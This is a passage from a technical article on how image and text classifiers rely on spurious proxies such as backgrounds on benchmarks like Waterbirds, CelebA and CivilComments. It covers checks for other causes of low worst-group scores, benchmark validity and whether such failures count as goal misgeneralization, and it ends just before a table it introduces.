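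The result for the network that stopped after one pass is the easiest to interpret. Its average error is 6.2%. Suppose waterbirds on land are its worst group. Even if all the error outside that group fell on waterbirds on water, which carry 22% of the weight, the network would still have got at least 77% of those right. So it answers "waterbird" for most waterbirds on water but for only about one in fifteen on land. Random guessing or always answering "landbird" wouldn't produce that pattern, so the answers follow the background. The same arithmetic leads to the same conclusion if landbirds on water are the worst group.

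Colored MNIST gives an even clearer case. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) reports that average-loss training gets 3.4% in the worst group and 12.9% on average, close to the 0% and 10% that the colour-only rule gets. (The paper defines the average with training weights, but average-loss training is unlikely to score only 12.9% on the mixture it was optimised for, so this figure presumably comes from the test environment.) A network that had learned nothing about the images could not score far below chance in both conflict groups, so this one must have picked up the colour.

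What about 60%? It could come from a network that recognises the bird in 60% of pictures and goes by the background in the rest, or from one that recognises it in 20% and guesses the other 80%. A small model separates these. Let r be the share of pictures on which the network answers by the bird, b the share on which it answers by the background, and u the share on which it guesses evenly, with r + b + u = 1. Then for one kind of bird

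accuracy where the background conflicts = r + u/2,

accuracy where the background agrees = r + b + u/2,

and the difference between the two is b. For the network of Liu and colleagues, the waterbird scores of 96.3% and 72.6% give b = 24%, u = 7% and r = 69%. The landbird scores give b = 26%. Sagawa and colleagues' converged network has only its worst-group score and its average to go on, but if its worst group is waterbirds on land, the same kind of bound as before puts b somewhere between 30% and 40%. The second reading, mostly guessing, is ruled out.

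The model is crude, because a real network combines the two kinds of evidence instead of choosing between rules, and its guesses probably lean towards "landbird", the more common label. But the comparison doesn't depend on those details. If swapping the background changes the accuracy on the same kind of bird, the background affects the answers, and the size of the change is a rough measure of how often.

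CelebA's worst-group scores are lower, but they need a different reading. A network that used only gender would never answer "blond", so it would score 0% on both blond men and blond women. Liu and colleagues' network got 47.2% of blond men and 89.1% of blond women right, so it clearly detects hair colour, and its score below 50% for the men doesn't mean that it classifies by gender. It seems to need stronger evidence of blond hair when the face is a man's, which fits the training data, where blond men are rare.

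### Perfect on the training set

The converged networks fitted even the 56 waterbirds on land perfectly, but they could have done so by memorising details peculiar to each photograph, which would not help with new ones.

The runs with a strong penalty suggest that memorising is only part of the story, at least for Waterbirds. The penalty kept the network from fitting the exceptions, so it got 35.7% of the waterbirds on land right in training, which is 20 of the 56, and 21.3% of new ones. Without the strong penalty, it fitted all 56 and got 60.0% of new ones. Pure memorisation would have left the test score where it was, so the network seems to have learned something general about birds from its few exceptions. CelebA went differently. Lifting the penalty raised accuracy on blond men in training from 40.4% to 99.9% but moved the test score only from 37.8% to 41.1%, so there nearly all of the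 extra fitting was memorising. (The runs also differed in learning rate, so this comparison isn't a clean experiment.)

In either case, once the network is large enough to memorise the training set, its worst-group score on that set is no evidence of what it relies on, so the conflict examples have to be ones it was not trained on.

### Choices that move the score

Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 6.7% after one pass through the training data and 60.0% after three hundred. Joshi and colleagues connect this to the order in which networks learn, since the proxies in Waterbirds and CelebA are simple and the network picks them up very early. A network stopped early to save time is likely to be at its most dependent on the background, and its average accuracy will not show this.

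On these benchmarks, researchers usually train many versions of a model with different settings and keep the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels there. Models trained on average loss and selected this way scored 72.6% on Waterbirds in the experiments of Liu and colleagues and 80.1% in those of Joshi and colleagues, who tried 16 random combinations of settings for each method, reran the best three with different random seeds, and reported the best result. On CelebA, Joshi and colleagues reached 78.7%, compared with 41.1% for the converged network in 2019. But their CelebA network's average accuracy was 83.4%, lower than the 85.1% a classifier gets by never predicting "blond". Their network probably gained accuracy on blond men partly by predicting "blond" more readily for everyone.

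Worst-group accuracy varies widely with the settings used. Joshi and colleagues trained more than 5,000 models with average-loss training and eight methods for improving worst-group accuracy. Within the recommended ranges, the worst settings reached at most 30% of the worst-group accuracy that the best settings did.

In a test for pursuit of a wrong goal, what the score measures depends on how the model version was selected. Picking the version with the best worst-group score tests whether at least one run of ordinary training avoids the proxy. To test what ordinary training tends to produce, selection should use average accuracy or be skipped, since a developer who doesn't know the proxy can't select against it. Scores of 80.1% and 60.0% can therefore both be correct under different selection methods.

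The fewer examples a group has, the less certain its measured accuracy is. If a group has m test images and the measured accuracy is a, the standard error is √(a(1 − a)/m), and the 95% confidence interval is about a ± 1.96 standard errors. For 60.0% of 642 waterbirds on land, this gives 56% to 64%. If the test set had kept the training proportions, it would have had about 64 such birds, and the interval would be 48% to 72%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. For CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues report 47.8% with a standard deviation of 3.7 points, which implies about 180 blond men in the test set. The interval around the converged network's 41.1% is then 34% to 48%, and the three-point gain from lifting the penalty is well within the noise.

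Small groups affect the choice of settings more than the final score. The Waterbirds validation set has 1,199 images, of which only about 130 are waterbirds on land, so a score of 70% on that group has a margin of error of about eight points. Choosing among 16 settings therefore depends partly on chance. None of these intervals includes the variation between training runs, and measuring it requires repeating the training with other random seeds.

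Taking a minimum also biases the score downward. When several groups have similar true accuracies, the lowest measured one is low partly by chance, and this effect grows with the number of groups. In Liu and colleagues' results, the two conflict groups differ by only 0.7 points, so which one counts as the worst is close to arbitrary. In the Amazon reviews dataset in WILDS, each reviewer is a group, and there are so many that the score is the accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers instead of the minimum. Koh and colleagues measured 71.9% on average and 53.8% at the 10th percentile. They calculated that if every reviewer had the same true accuracy, the 10th percentile would still be 65.4%, so chance alone accounts for more than a third of the gap between the average and the 10th percentile.

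### CivilComments

The first WILDS baseline for the toxicity task had an average accuracy of 92.6% and correctly classified 69.2% of the non-toxic comments that mention Black people, according to figures that Liu and colleagues quote. Their own average-loss run had the same average accuracy and scored 59.4% in its worst group. That average is only about four points above the score for always answering "non-toxic".

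Always answering "non-toxic" would also get every non-toxic comment right, whichever identity it mentions. A bias towards the more common label therefore can't explain the network's shortfall on non-toxic comments about Black people, though it is the main alternative explanation for a low score on waterbirds. The network labels too many of these comments "toxic", as one would expect if mentioning an identity makes that output more likely.

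*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) found that average-loss training had the highest average accuracy but the lowest worst-group accuracy among the methods it compared. It also interprets a good worst-group score as a sign that the model does not tend to use identity as an indicator of toxicity. That inference is sound for the identities in the test, since a classifier that relied heavily on them would fail in some group. A low score is weaker evidence that the model does use identity this way, because low scores have many causes.

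Researchers who merge the eight identities into one group lose some of this information. Accuracy over the merged group can't be lower than accuracy for the identity with the lowest score, and will usually be higher. In *Fisher-Glass Learning* (2026), for example, a simple linear classifier trained on word counts had 44.0% accuracy on non-toxic comments mentioning Black people and 60.1% on those mentioning Muslims. The two labels were weighted equally in training, which makes the classifier predict "toxic" more often in general, so the proxy probably doesn't explain all of the shortfall.

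### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Average-loss training scores about as badly on the standard benchmarks as it did in 2019. Jo and colleagues report worst-group accuracy of 62.6% on Waterbirds and 47.7% on CelebA. On Waterbirds, *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) reports 64.9%, *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports 70.8% with the same ResNet-50 design, and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports 74.9%. The choice of settings can easily produce differences this large, so they are probably not progress. Methods designed to raise worst-group accuracy do much better, often reaching around 90%. The benchmarks are also still in use. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations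 and Label Noise* (2026) evaluates on Colored MNIST, Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments.

A newer variant of Waterbirds is more informative for questions about goals. It removes the exceptions from the training set, so the bird and the background predict the label equally well. Worst-group accuracy then falls from 64.9% to 46.4% in the *Superclass-Guided* experiments and from 74.9% to 33.4% in the background-swapping experiments. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, on both versions. CLIP's worst-group accuracy fell from 73.9% to 18.7%.

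When the data don't favour either feature, these networks rely strongly on the background. A small share of exceptions to the proxy reduces that reliance, as in the coin experiments, but much of the failure remains in Waterbirds. The three scores are far apart, so how strongly a network relies on the background seems to depend on the network and its training as well as on the data. The averages reported for the variant without exceptions, between 63% and 75%, must count test images equally. If groups were weighted by their share of the training data, the conflict groups would have no weight and the averages would be close to 100%.

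Larger pretrained networks have better scores. *A²* (2026) tested four sizes of DINOv2, a family of image networks that learn from pictures without labels:

| DINOv2 network | Parameters | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 88.7% | 72.7% |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 94.4% | 84.0% |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 96.9% | 89.3% |
| ViT-G | 1.1 billion | 97.8% | 92.8% |

Feeding the smallest network a larger version of each picture raised its worst-group score to 81.6%, and the largest network scored 95.3% when a small network chose which part of the picture it looked at. These gains suggest that some of the errors came from not seeing the bird well enough. *A²* lists these networks separately from earlier systems "trained on Waterbirds", so the trend with size may not hold for a large network trained on the skewed data. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations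 in Linear Probes* (2026) found a similar improvement in language models on MultiNLI, where DeBERTa-v3 had much higher worst-group accuracy than BERT, and attributed it to general improvements since BERT.

Other models can be tested without training on Waterbirds. CLIP can classify a picture by checking which of several short descriptions fits it best. Used this way, called *zero-shot*, it scored 31.5% in the worst group in the background-swapping experiments. An open version of CLIP scored 46.9% in the *A²* experiments. *SpurLens* (2025) asked multimodal language models, which accept both pictures and text, whether the image contained a waterbird. Qwen scored 64.0% in its worst group. LLaVA scored 13.2% in its worst group and 99.8% in its best.

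These low scores can't come from the 95% correlation in the training set, since the models never trained on that set. They may have learned the association from ordinary photographs, where waterbirds mostly appear near water. *SpurLens* warns that the models may also err because birds pasted onto unrelated backgrounds look unlike anything they trained on, but it still treats the gaps between groups as a clear sign that the models rely on the background.

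## Rule out other causes of a low score

A gap in accuracy between two groups is evidence that a network relies on the proxy only if the groups are otherwise alike, and they rarely are. In Waterbirds, for example, the training set has only 56 waterbirds on land, "waterbird" is the rarer of the two labels, and some of the birds with that label are landbirds. Any of these could lower a network's score on waterbirds on land even if it ignored backgrounds.

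| Other cause | Sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples in the group | The score climbs steeply with more data, and a model without access to the proxy also does badly | Train both kinds of model on samples of increasing size |
| Too few examples of one label | Accuracy on that label is low whatever the proxy's value | Compare groups that share a label, then rebalance the labels alone and score again |
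| Harder examples | Models that can't profit from the proxy fail on the same examples | Score the group with a model trained on balanced groups |
| Wrong labels | Errors pile up in a few subcategories, on both values of the proxy | Correct the labels and score again |
| A change inside the group | Its training and test examples differ in something besides the proxy | Redraw the split so that both parts have the same mix |

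Badly chosen training settings can also sink a score, as Joshi and colleagues found, but a wider search takes care of that.

### Too little data

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) offers a way to tell a shortage of data from reliance on a proxy. On a version of Colored MNIST, it compares the usual network's accuracy on shifted data with that of a network that gets the images in grey and so can't be influenced by colour.

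| Training images | Grey images | Coloured images, average-loss training | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 82.0% | 69.0% | 13 points |
| 2,000 | 93.0% | 90.0% | 3 points |

(This version must have far fewer corrupted labels than the original, in which no colour-blind model can average above 75%.)

Trained on 500 images, the usual network scores 24 points lower than a colour-blind network trained on 2,000. Eleven of those points are due to the shortage of data, because the colour-blind network also loses them when trained on 500 images, and the other 13 are due to colour. The colour penalty shrinks to 3 points with 2,000 images, so the two causes are not independent. A network trained on few digits learns their shapes poorly, and colour is easier to use. Invariant risk minimisation, the training method for which Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST, recovered only 3 of the 13 points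 with 500 images, little more than the variation between runs.

Group size can't fully explain a low score either. CelebA's training set has about 25 times as many blond men as Waterbirds' has waterbirds on land, but the networks that Sagawa and colleagues trained to convergence were less accurate on the blond men.

A shortage of one label is easier to rule out. It lowers accuracy on the rare label on every background, so it can't explain why the average-loss network of Liu and colleagues did so much worse on waterbirds when they were on land, or why its accuracy on landbirds, which have the common label, was 26 points lower when they were on water. CelebA is less clear-cut. Blond hair is rare overall and much rarer among men, so a network that has learned to answer "blond" less often will miss a larger share of blond men than of blond women if men's hair is also harder to judge from the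 photographs. Giving the two labels equal weight in training, without using the gender annotation, would show how much of the gap between blond men and blond women remains.

### Pictures that are hard for any model

A conflict group may have more than its share of blurred, cropped or odd examples. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) computes a confusion score for each test picture from the probabilities a trained model assigns to the classes. Shifted test sets had higher average confusion than ordinary ones, and error rates rose with the score. The paper concludes that a shift towards confusing pictures is a major source of the drop in accuracy.

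This explanation isn't entirely innocent, because the score depends on the model, and the paper treats it as a measure of how far correlations from the training data are present in a picture. One example is a sea background, which goes with the class "ship". A picture of something else at sea could confuse a model because the model relies on the background as a proxy for the class. A model's own uncertainty therefore can't distinguish a hard picture from a misleading one, so the check needs a reference model that has no reason to use the proxy.

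Bell and colleagues' statistic K can roughly separate reliance on the annotated proxy from other causes of a low score. It compares how well a reweighted network and an average-loss network explain the worst test group, and it is negative when the reweighted network explains that group less well. K is 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, while the best training method they tried on each dataset reached 87.0% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and only 37.8% on NICO++. K therefore gives no sign that the annotated proxy is what makes NICO++ hard, and ranking the two datasets by worst-group accuracy alone would wrongly suggest that the proxy causes more difficulty there.

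K does have weaknesses as a check. It requires group labels, and when Bell and colleagues corrupted the proxy annotations, it became less reliable.

### Birds with the wrong label

Wrong labels in Waterbirds can make a harder test look easier. Jo and colleagues built a version of the dataset in which the waterbirds on land were of different species in training and testing, which should have made it harder. Yet group DRO, a method from Sagawa and colleagues that minimises the worst group's loss instead of the mean loss, had a worst-group accuracy of 91.7% on this version and 90.6% on the original.

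This was because the original labels count three landbirds, the Western Wood-Pewee, the Eastern Towhee and the Western Meadowlark, as waterbirds. Asgari and colleagues had reported the error in 2022, and Jo and colleagues had corrected it in their altered version. When Jo and colleagues corrected it in the original as well, worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1% for group DRO and from 90.8% to 95.1% for their own method. The label errors therefore accounted for between a third and a half of the apparent remaining failures.

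Label errors can look like reliance on the background. Suppose a meadowlark on a land background is labeled "waterbird". A network that answers "landbird" is right about the bird, but its answer is scored as an error, just as if the land background had misled it about a real waterbird. A meadowlark on water with the same wrong label would distinguish the two causes. A network that goes by the bird will answer "landbird" and lose that point too, while a network that goes by the background will answer "waterbird" and be marked correct. Label errors can't account for most of the original failure, though. Average-loss training scored 62.6% in the experiments of Jo and colleagues, and a gain of four or five points would still leave it far behind.

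Some labels in Colored MNIST are deliberately wrong, so even a model that reads every digit correctly would score only 75%. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy of 73.1% is therefore close to the best possible.

### A group that changes between training and test

Jo and colleagues changed the makeup of the smallest group between training and test in three datasets, including Waterbirds. In Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were waterfowl such as mallards and grebes in training, and seabirds such as gulls and puffins in the test. In CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training and wore glasses in the test. In Colored MNIST, the red digits with label 1 were rotated by 90 degrees in the test. The groups kept their definitions, so the change would not have appeared in the usual description of the benchmark.

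They tested four existing methods that use group labels: group DRO; LISA, which blends training images; DFR, which retrains only the last layer on balanced data; and PDE, which starts with a balanced set and expands it in stages. The figures are worst-group accuracies before and after the change.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% → 91.7% | 89.3% → 59.8% | 73.1% → 65.9% |
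| LISA | 89.2% → 79.1% | 89.3% → 60.6% | 73.3% → 42.9% |
| DFR | 90.2% → 89.2% | 80.7% → 50.3% | 59.8% → 28.0% |
| PDE | 90.3% → 84.4% | 91.0% → 56.3% | 72.6% → 65.3% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.8% → 93.7% | 90.4% → 72.1% | 73.6% → 71.8% |

(The "before" figures for Waterbirds come from the uncorrected labels, which is why two of them go up.)

PDE had the highest worst-group accuracy on CelebA, but it then fell 34.7 points to 56.3%, while its average accuracy moved only from 92.0% to 91.6%. The result varied widely across its three runs, with a standard deviation of 11.2 points, but every method lost at least 18 points. Someone who saw only the 56.3% might well conclude that PDE had failed to stop the network from relying on gender, even though neither gender nor hair colour had been changed.

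Whether this counts as a different cause from proxy reliance depends on the case. The failure on turned digits looks like a lack of skill, since the network was trained on these digits only upright. The glasses are more ambiguous. Some men in the training data surely wore glasses, but none of them were blond, so the network may have learned to use glasses as a second proxy that no group label captures. The seabirds are similar, because every seabird in the altered training set presumably had water behind it. An apparent change within a group may therefore involve a proxy that the builders hadn't listed.

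This worry is smaller for the standard benchmarks. Jo and colleagues found that the species of waterbirds on land are spread fairly evenly over the original training, validation and test sets, and that most blond men in each of CelebA's three sets don't wear glasses.

### Swap the proxy and leave everything else alone

The most direct check is to present each test object once with each value of the proxy and count how often the model's answer changes. In Waterbirds, this means pasting the same cut-out bird onto a land scene and a water scene. The bird's blurriness and label are the same in both pictures, so neither blur nor a wrong label can explain a change in the answer.

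Papers on Waterbirds usually report group accuracies instead of this count, but for a task with two labels the accuracies come close to determining it. Let a be the accuracy on one kind of bird when the background agrees with the label, c the accuracy when it conflicts, and s the share of birds for which a swap changes the answer. A bird whose answer changes is right on exactly one of its two backgrounds. Suppose a share x is right only on the agreeing background and a share y only on the conflicting one. Then

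s = x + y, while a − c = x − y,

so s is at least a − c. Every such bird also contributes one error, on one background or the other, so s can't exceed the two error rates added together:

a − c ≤ s ≤ (1 − a) + (1 − c).

If Sagawa and colleagues chose at random which half of the test birds went on each background, a and c describe the same population of birds, and the formula applies. For Liu and colleagues' network, swapping the background would change the answer for between 23.7% and 31.1% of waterbirds and between 26.0% and 27.4% of landbirds. Sampling error widens these ranges by about four points at each end for waterbirds and two for landbirds. Roughly a quarter of this network's answers therefore depend on the background, and label noise and blur cannot explain that.

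The same shortcut doesn't work for CelebA. Its blond men and blond women are different people, so the 42-point gap between their accuracies may partly reflect lighting, hair length or photo quality. An experimenter would have to edit the pictures, and it is hard to change a face's apparent gender without also changing the make-up or hair, so the original and edited pictures would still differ in more than gender.

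Bell and colleagues ran a test close to a swap by replacing the Waterbirds scenes with plain grey. They used K, which measures how well two networks fit the worst group. K fell, as expected if the scenes were causing the problem, but it did not fall in a version of the data where background and bird were uncorrelated. However, grey backgrounds remove the proxy instead of reversing it, and K doesn't measure how many answers change.

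If a network's answer changes when the background is swapped, the background affects its output. That doesn't show that the network was wrong to use the background, which is fair evidence when the bird is hard to make out. An unchanged answer doesn't show that the network is free of the proxy internally. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) compared models on ordinary data and on data in which the experimenters had intervened on a variable. Every model whose accuracy dropped a lot also had internal features that depended strongly on each other in the interventional data, but some models with strong dependence lost little accuracy. The rank correlation between dependence and accuracy loss was 0.75. A network can therefore pass a swap test on one set of pictures and still have internal dependence that would make it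 fail on another.

### Benchmarks that disagree with each other

The checks so far concern one score on one dataset. A harder problem is that results for the same training methods conflict across datasets. Bell and colleagues first noticed this in published figures from SubpopBench, the benchmark that Yang, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Change is Hard* (2023). SubpopBench covers 22 training methods and several kinds of subpopulation shift, including imbalances between groups or labels and groups missing from the training data, so it is broader than a test of proxies.

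DFR ranked first on Waterbirds and second-last on NICO++, and the two sets of scores were negatively correlated across all the methods. A ceiling effect can't explain this, because the methods averaged 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, with similar standard deviations of 6.2 and 5.8 points. The values of K suggest a simpler explanation, that only Waterbirds measures reliance on a proxy.

Bell and colleagues then proposed three criteria for a valid benchmark. Average-loss training must do much worse on some groups than on others. Different training methods must get different worst-group scores. And the benchmark must agree most with benchmarks of similar K, a property they call *convergent validity*. To measure it, they plot how well two benchmarks agree against the difference between their K values. The measure is the negative of the slope, so higher is better.

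| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups, average-loss training | Spread between methods, worst group | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.6 | 13.9 | 0.34 |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.4 | 8.1 | 0.30 |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.7 | 22.5 | 0.24 |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.7 | 2.2 | 0.03 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.04 |

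The spreads are standard deviations in percentage points. ImageNetBG, a set of object photographs for studying backgrounds, fails all three criteria, and MultiNLI fails only the last.

These criteria are for people choosing a training method, and not all of them matter to someone judging a single model. A benchmark on which every method scores alike is useless for ranking methods but might still reveal that a network relies on the background. Requiring average-loss training to fail creates the same selection problem as in WILDS, because it excludes the datasets on which that training works adequately. Convergent validity is the least reliable of the three criteria because it depends on K and on a line through a handful of points.

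The top places in these rankings deserve little weight. In Bell and colleagues' runs on Waterbirds, LISA came first at 87.0%, and simple reweighting scored 86.7%. If the worst group is the 642 waterbirds on land, the margin of error is about 2.6 points, which is much larger than that gap. Bell and colleagues advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark with the nearest K. This gave the best result for five of eight datasets, but its gain over averaging across all the benchmarks was at most about two points, and on one dataset it did more than three points worse.

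### Shifts that leave the proxy useful

A benchmark can also fail in a quieter way, by having a test set in which the proxy still works. Researchers have often found that when they train many models and plot each one's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy on shifted data, the points fall near a rising line. This is called *accuracy on the line*. In the form that Miller and colleagues gave it in 2021, it says that for every model f,

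| Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy of f) − a · Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy of f) | ≤ ε,

where a is a constant, ε is small, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. Many people took the pattern as good news. If better models are also better after a shift, they reasoned, then proxies must rarely do harm.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, draw the opposite conclusion. A model that exploits a proxy gains accuracy on ordinary data, but it should lose accuracy on shifted data if the shift makes the proxy misleading. The two accuracies should then stop rising together across models. If they still rise together closely, this suggests that the shift never tested reliance on the proxy. The paper derives conditions under which a shift reveals such reliance. A workshop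 paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives the main condition, which is that the proxy's link with the label must reverse in the shifted data or become noisy enough.

Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes an audit of leading datasets, most of which still showed accuracy on the line. The audit drew on WILDS and DomainBed, another widely used suite. Koyejo, one of the paper's authors, gives the example of chest X-rays used to detect a collapsed lung. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after they have made the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube would do well at any hospital whose positive images also tend to show one, but it would miss patients who haven't been diagnosed yet.

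A shift between training and test data can reverse which training method scores higher. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) built three kinds of misleading shortcut into each of three text datasets and reversed the shortcut in the test data. In all nine combinations, average-loss training scored 2.2 to 11.7 points higher than invariant risk minimisation on ordinary data and 6.9 to 58.1 points lower on the reversed data.

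The argument has a gap, though, which matters for Waterbirds. It assumes that using the proxy raises ordinary accuracy. Imagine a family of models that go by the intended feature in a share r of cases and by the proxy in the rest. On Colored MNIST, with colour right for 85% of the pooled training images and the digit right for 75%,

ordinary accuracy = 0.85 − 0.10r, and shifted accuracy = 0.10 + 0.65r.

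As r grows, one falls and the other rises, which is the broken line that Salaudeen and colleagues expect. On Waterbirds, where the bird is always right and the background is right for 95% of training images,

ordinary accuracy = 0.95 + 0.05r, and accuracy in the conflict groups = r.

Average and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds would rise together across models that differ only in how much they use the background, even though the benchmark thoroughly reverses that proxy. The four training runs that Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2019 fit this pattern, as the two with lower average accuracy also had much lower worst-group accuracy. Four runs of one network are not enough to represent a large and varied population of models, and a network that is poor at recognising birds does gain average accuracy from the background. But a positive correlation alone isn't a good reason to discard a benchmark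 whose builders know that they reversed the proxy.

It also means that the criterion favours datasets that reward reliance on the proxy. That is sensible for improving robustness, but such datasets, like Colored MNIST, are less informative about whether training produces wrong goals by itself.

### What pooling hides

For found data, where nobody reversed anything on purpose, the rising line may come from mixing two kinds of test example. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for subsets of the shifted data on which the line slopes the other way. Their method, OODSelect, works as follows:

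1. Train a large and varied population of models on the same ordinary data, and measure each one's ordinary accuracy.
2. Record, for every model and every shifted example, whether the model got it right.
3. Fix a subset size S, and search for the S examples on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with ordinary accuracy across the models.

Trying every subset is hopeless, so the search gives each example j a weight s_j between 0 and 1 and uses gradient descent to minimise

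corr(ordinary accuracy, accuracy on the weighted examples) + λ · (S − Σ s_j)²,

where the last term keeps the size of the subset near S. The models that guide the selection are separate from those on which the result is tested, so the subset can't simply fit the quirks of particular networks.

On chest X-rays from a hospital system that the models had not trained on, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 for the full set. For a subset of 55,000 images, more than three quarters of the set, it was −0.60, so models that scored higher on the ordinary test tended to do worse on those images. The table gives, for each dataset, the largest subset with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

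| Dataset and task | Shifted examples | Largest subset with a falling line | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays: any finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments: toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5: tumour or normal tissue | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS: objects, across photo collections | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon, hospital 4: tumour or normal tissue | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
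| Terra Incognita: wildlife, across camera sites | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS: objects, from photographs and art to sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

Salaudeen and colleagues tested whether OODSelect just collects hard or mislabelled examples by also picking the examples that the most models got wrong. On those, the correlation was near zero, since good and bad models alike fail on a picture too blurred to read. A negative correlation requires better models to do worse, and difficulty alone doesn't produce that. Images labelled "no finding" made up almost the same share of the chest X-ray subset (39%) as of the full set (38%), so a shift in that label isn't the cause either.

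Wrong labels are harder to dismiss than this comparison suggests. If the labels are wrong only in the shifted data, a better model will more often give the true answer and be marked wrong, which also makes the line fall. It is implausible that 77% of the X-rays have wrong labels, but hospitals may differ in what they record as a finding, and a model that had learned one hospital system's conventions very well would then score worse at another. The better models did worse on patients with pleural conditions and an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the region around the heart), where hospitals might differ in this way.

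The method also can't be used with a single model. On VLCS, Salaudeen and colleagues needed about 1,010 models before adding another changed the correlation by less than 1%. But it can suggest possible causes of a low score. In Terra Incognita, the examples that OODSelect left out looked like the training pictures, with bobcats centred in the frame by daylight, while those it selected showed bobcats half hidden or photographed in infrared. Daylight is a plausible proxy there, but the hidden bobcats are also harder to see. Separating these explanations would take pictures of equally visible animals by day and by night.

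## Decide whether the failure counts as a wrong goal

Suppose a network has passed all these checks, and its answers still change when only the background does. Nobody can look up a network's goal, so calling this a wrong goal requires a definition based on the network's behavior. Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization for anything that learns, including classifiers. Langosco and colleagues, in the 2022 version of the CoinRun paper, define it for agents. The two definitions give different results for some of the benchmarks, and applying either one requires settling details that can change the result.

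### What a network can do after a little tuning

On the provisional definition that Shah and colleagues give, a model is *capable* of a task in some setting if someone can quickly tune it to do the task well there, compared with teaching it from scratch. The tuning might be a better prompt, or training on a small amount of data. A model's behaviour is *consistent with a goal* if the model already does the corresponding task well, with no tuning. Several goals can be consistent with the same behaviour, and the model need not represent any of them internally. Goal misgeneralization then occurs if, in the test setting,

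- the model is capable of the intended task (call this the capability condition),
- its behaviour is not consistent with the intended goal, and
- its behaviour is consistent with some other goal (the goal condition).

The capability condition adds to Langosco and colleagues' proposal. It excludes models that could not do the intended task even if someone directed them to do it.

Shah and colleagues concede that what counts as quick tuning is "a thorny question", and in a toy example they stipulate an answer. An assistant scores flights on cost, number of stops and whether they leave at night, and multiplies each feature by a learned weight. Its user, Alice, likes cheap daytime flights without stops. The assistant learns from two past bookings, and in both she took the only non-stop flight on offer, so weights that give higher scores to expensive night flights fit her choices just as well.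 The assistant happens to end up with such weights. Shah and colleagues count any change to the three weights as quick tuning. The assistant is therefore capable of booking what Alice wants, because suitable weights exist, but not of a task that needs a fourth feature.

An image classifier has a part that works the same way. A network such as ResNet-50 turns a picture, through many layers, into a list of 2,048 numbers called *features*, and its last layer multiplies them by weights and adds them up. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, changed only those weights. Their method is DFR, which stands for Deep Feature Reweighting:

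1. Train the whole network on the skewed data with average-loss training.
2. Discard the last layer and leave the other layers as they are.
3. Take pictures that the network has not trained on, with equal numbers from every group, and compute their features.
4. Fit a logistic regression from the features to the labels, and use it as the new last layer.

For stability, they repeat the fit on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights. On Waterbirds, each fit uses only about 520 pictures from the validation set, roughly a ninth as many as the original training used.

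Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, repeated the experiment and reported all four groups:

| Waterbirds test group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 99.6% | 95.6% |
| Landbird on water | 86.5% | 91.3% |
| Waterbird on land | 72.9% | 92.6% |
| Waterbird on water | 96.5% | 95.1% |

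Changing the background used to cost 24 points for waterbirds and 13 for landbirds. After retraining it costs about 3 and 4. (Le and colleagues quote 92.6% as the new worst-group accuracy because they keep that name for the group that was worst at the start. The lowest score afterwards is the 91.3% for landbirds on water.)

The gain from retraining varies across datasets. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues report in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* that retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 69% to 91% on Waterbirds, from 44% to 89% on CelebA and from 61% to 79% on CivilComments, but only from 67% to 73% on MultiNLI. They also retrained the last layer of a network trained with group DRO, which aims to protect the worst group. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 90.6% before and 90.0% after. Average-loss training had evidently produced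 features about as good as group DRO's for telling the birds apart, and most of the failure came from how the last layer weighted those features.

Kirichenko and colleagues also report a result that involves no tuning. They trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested them on the usual pictures and on the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

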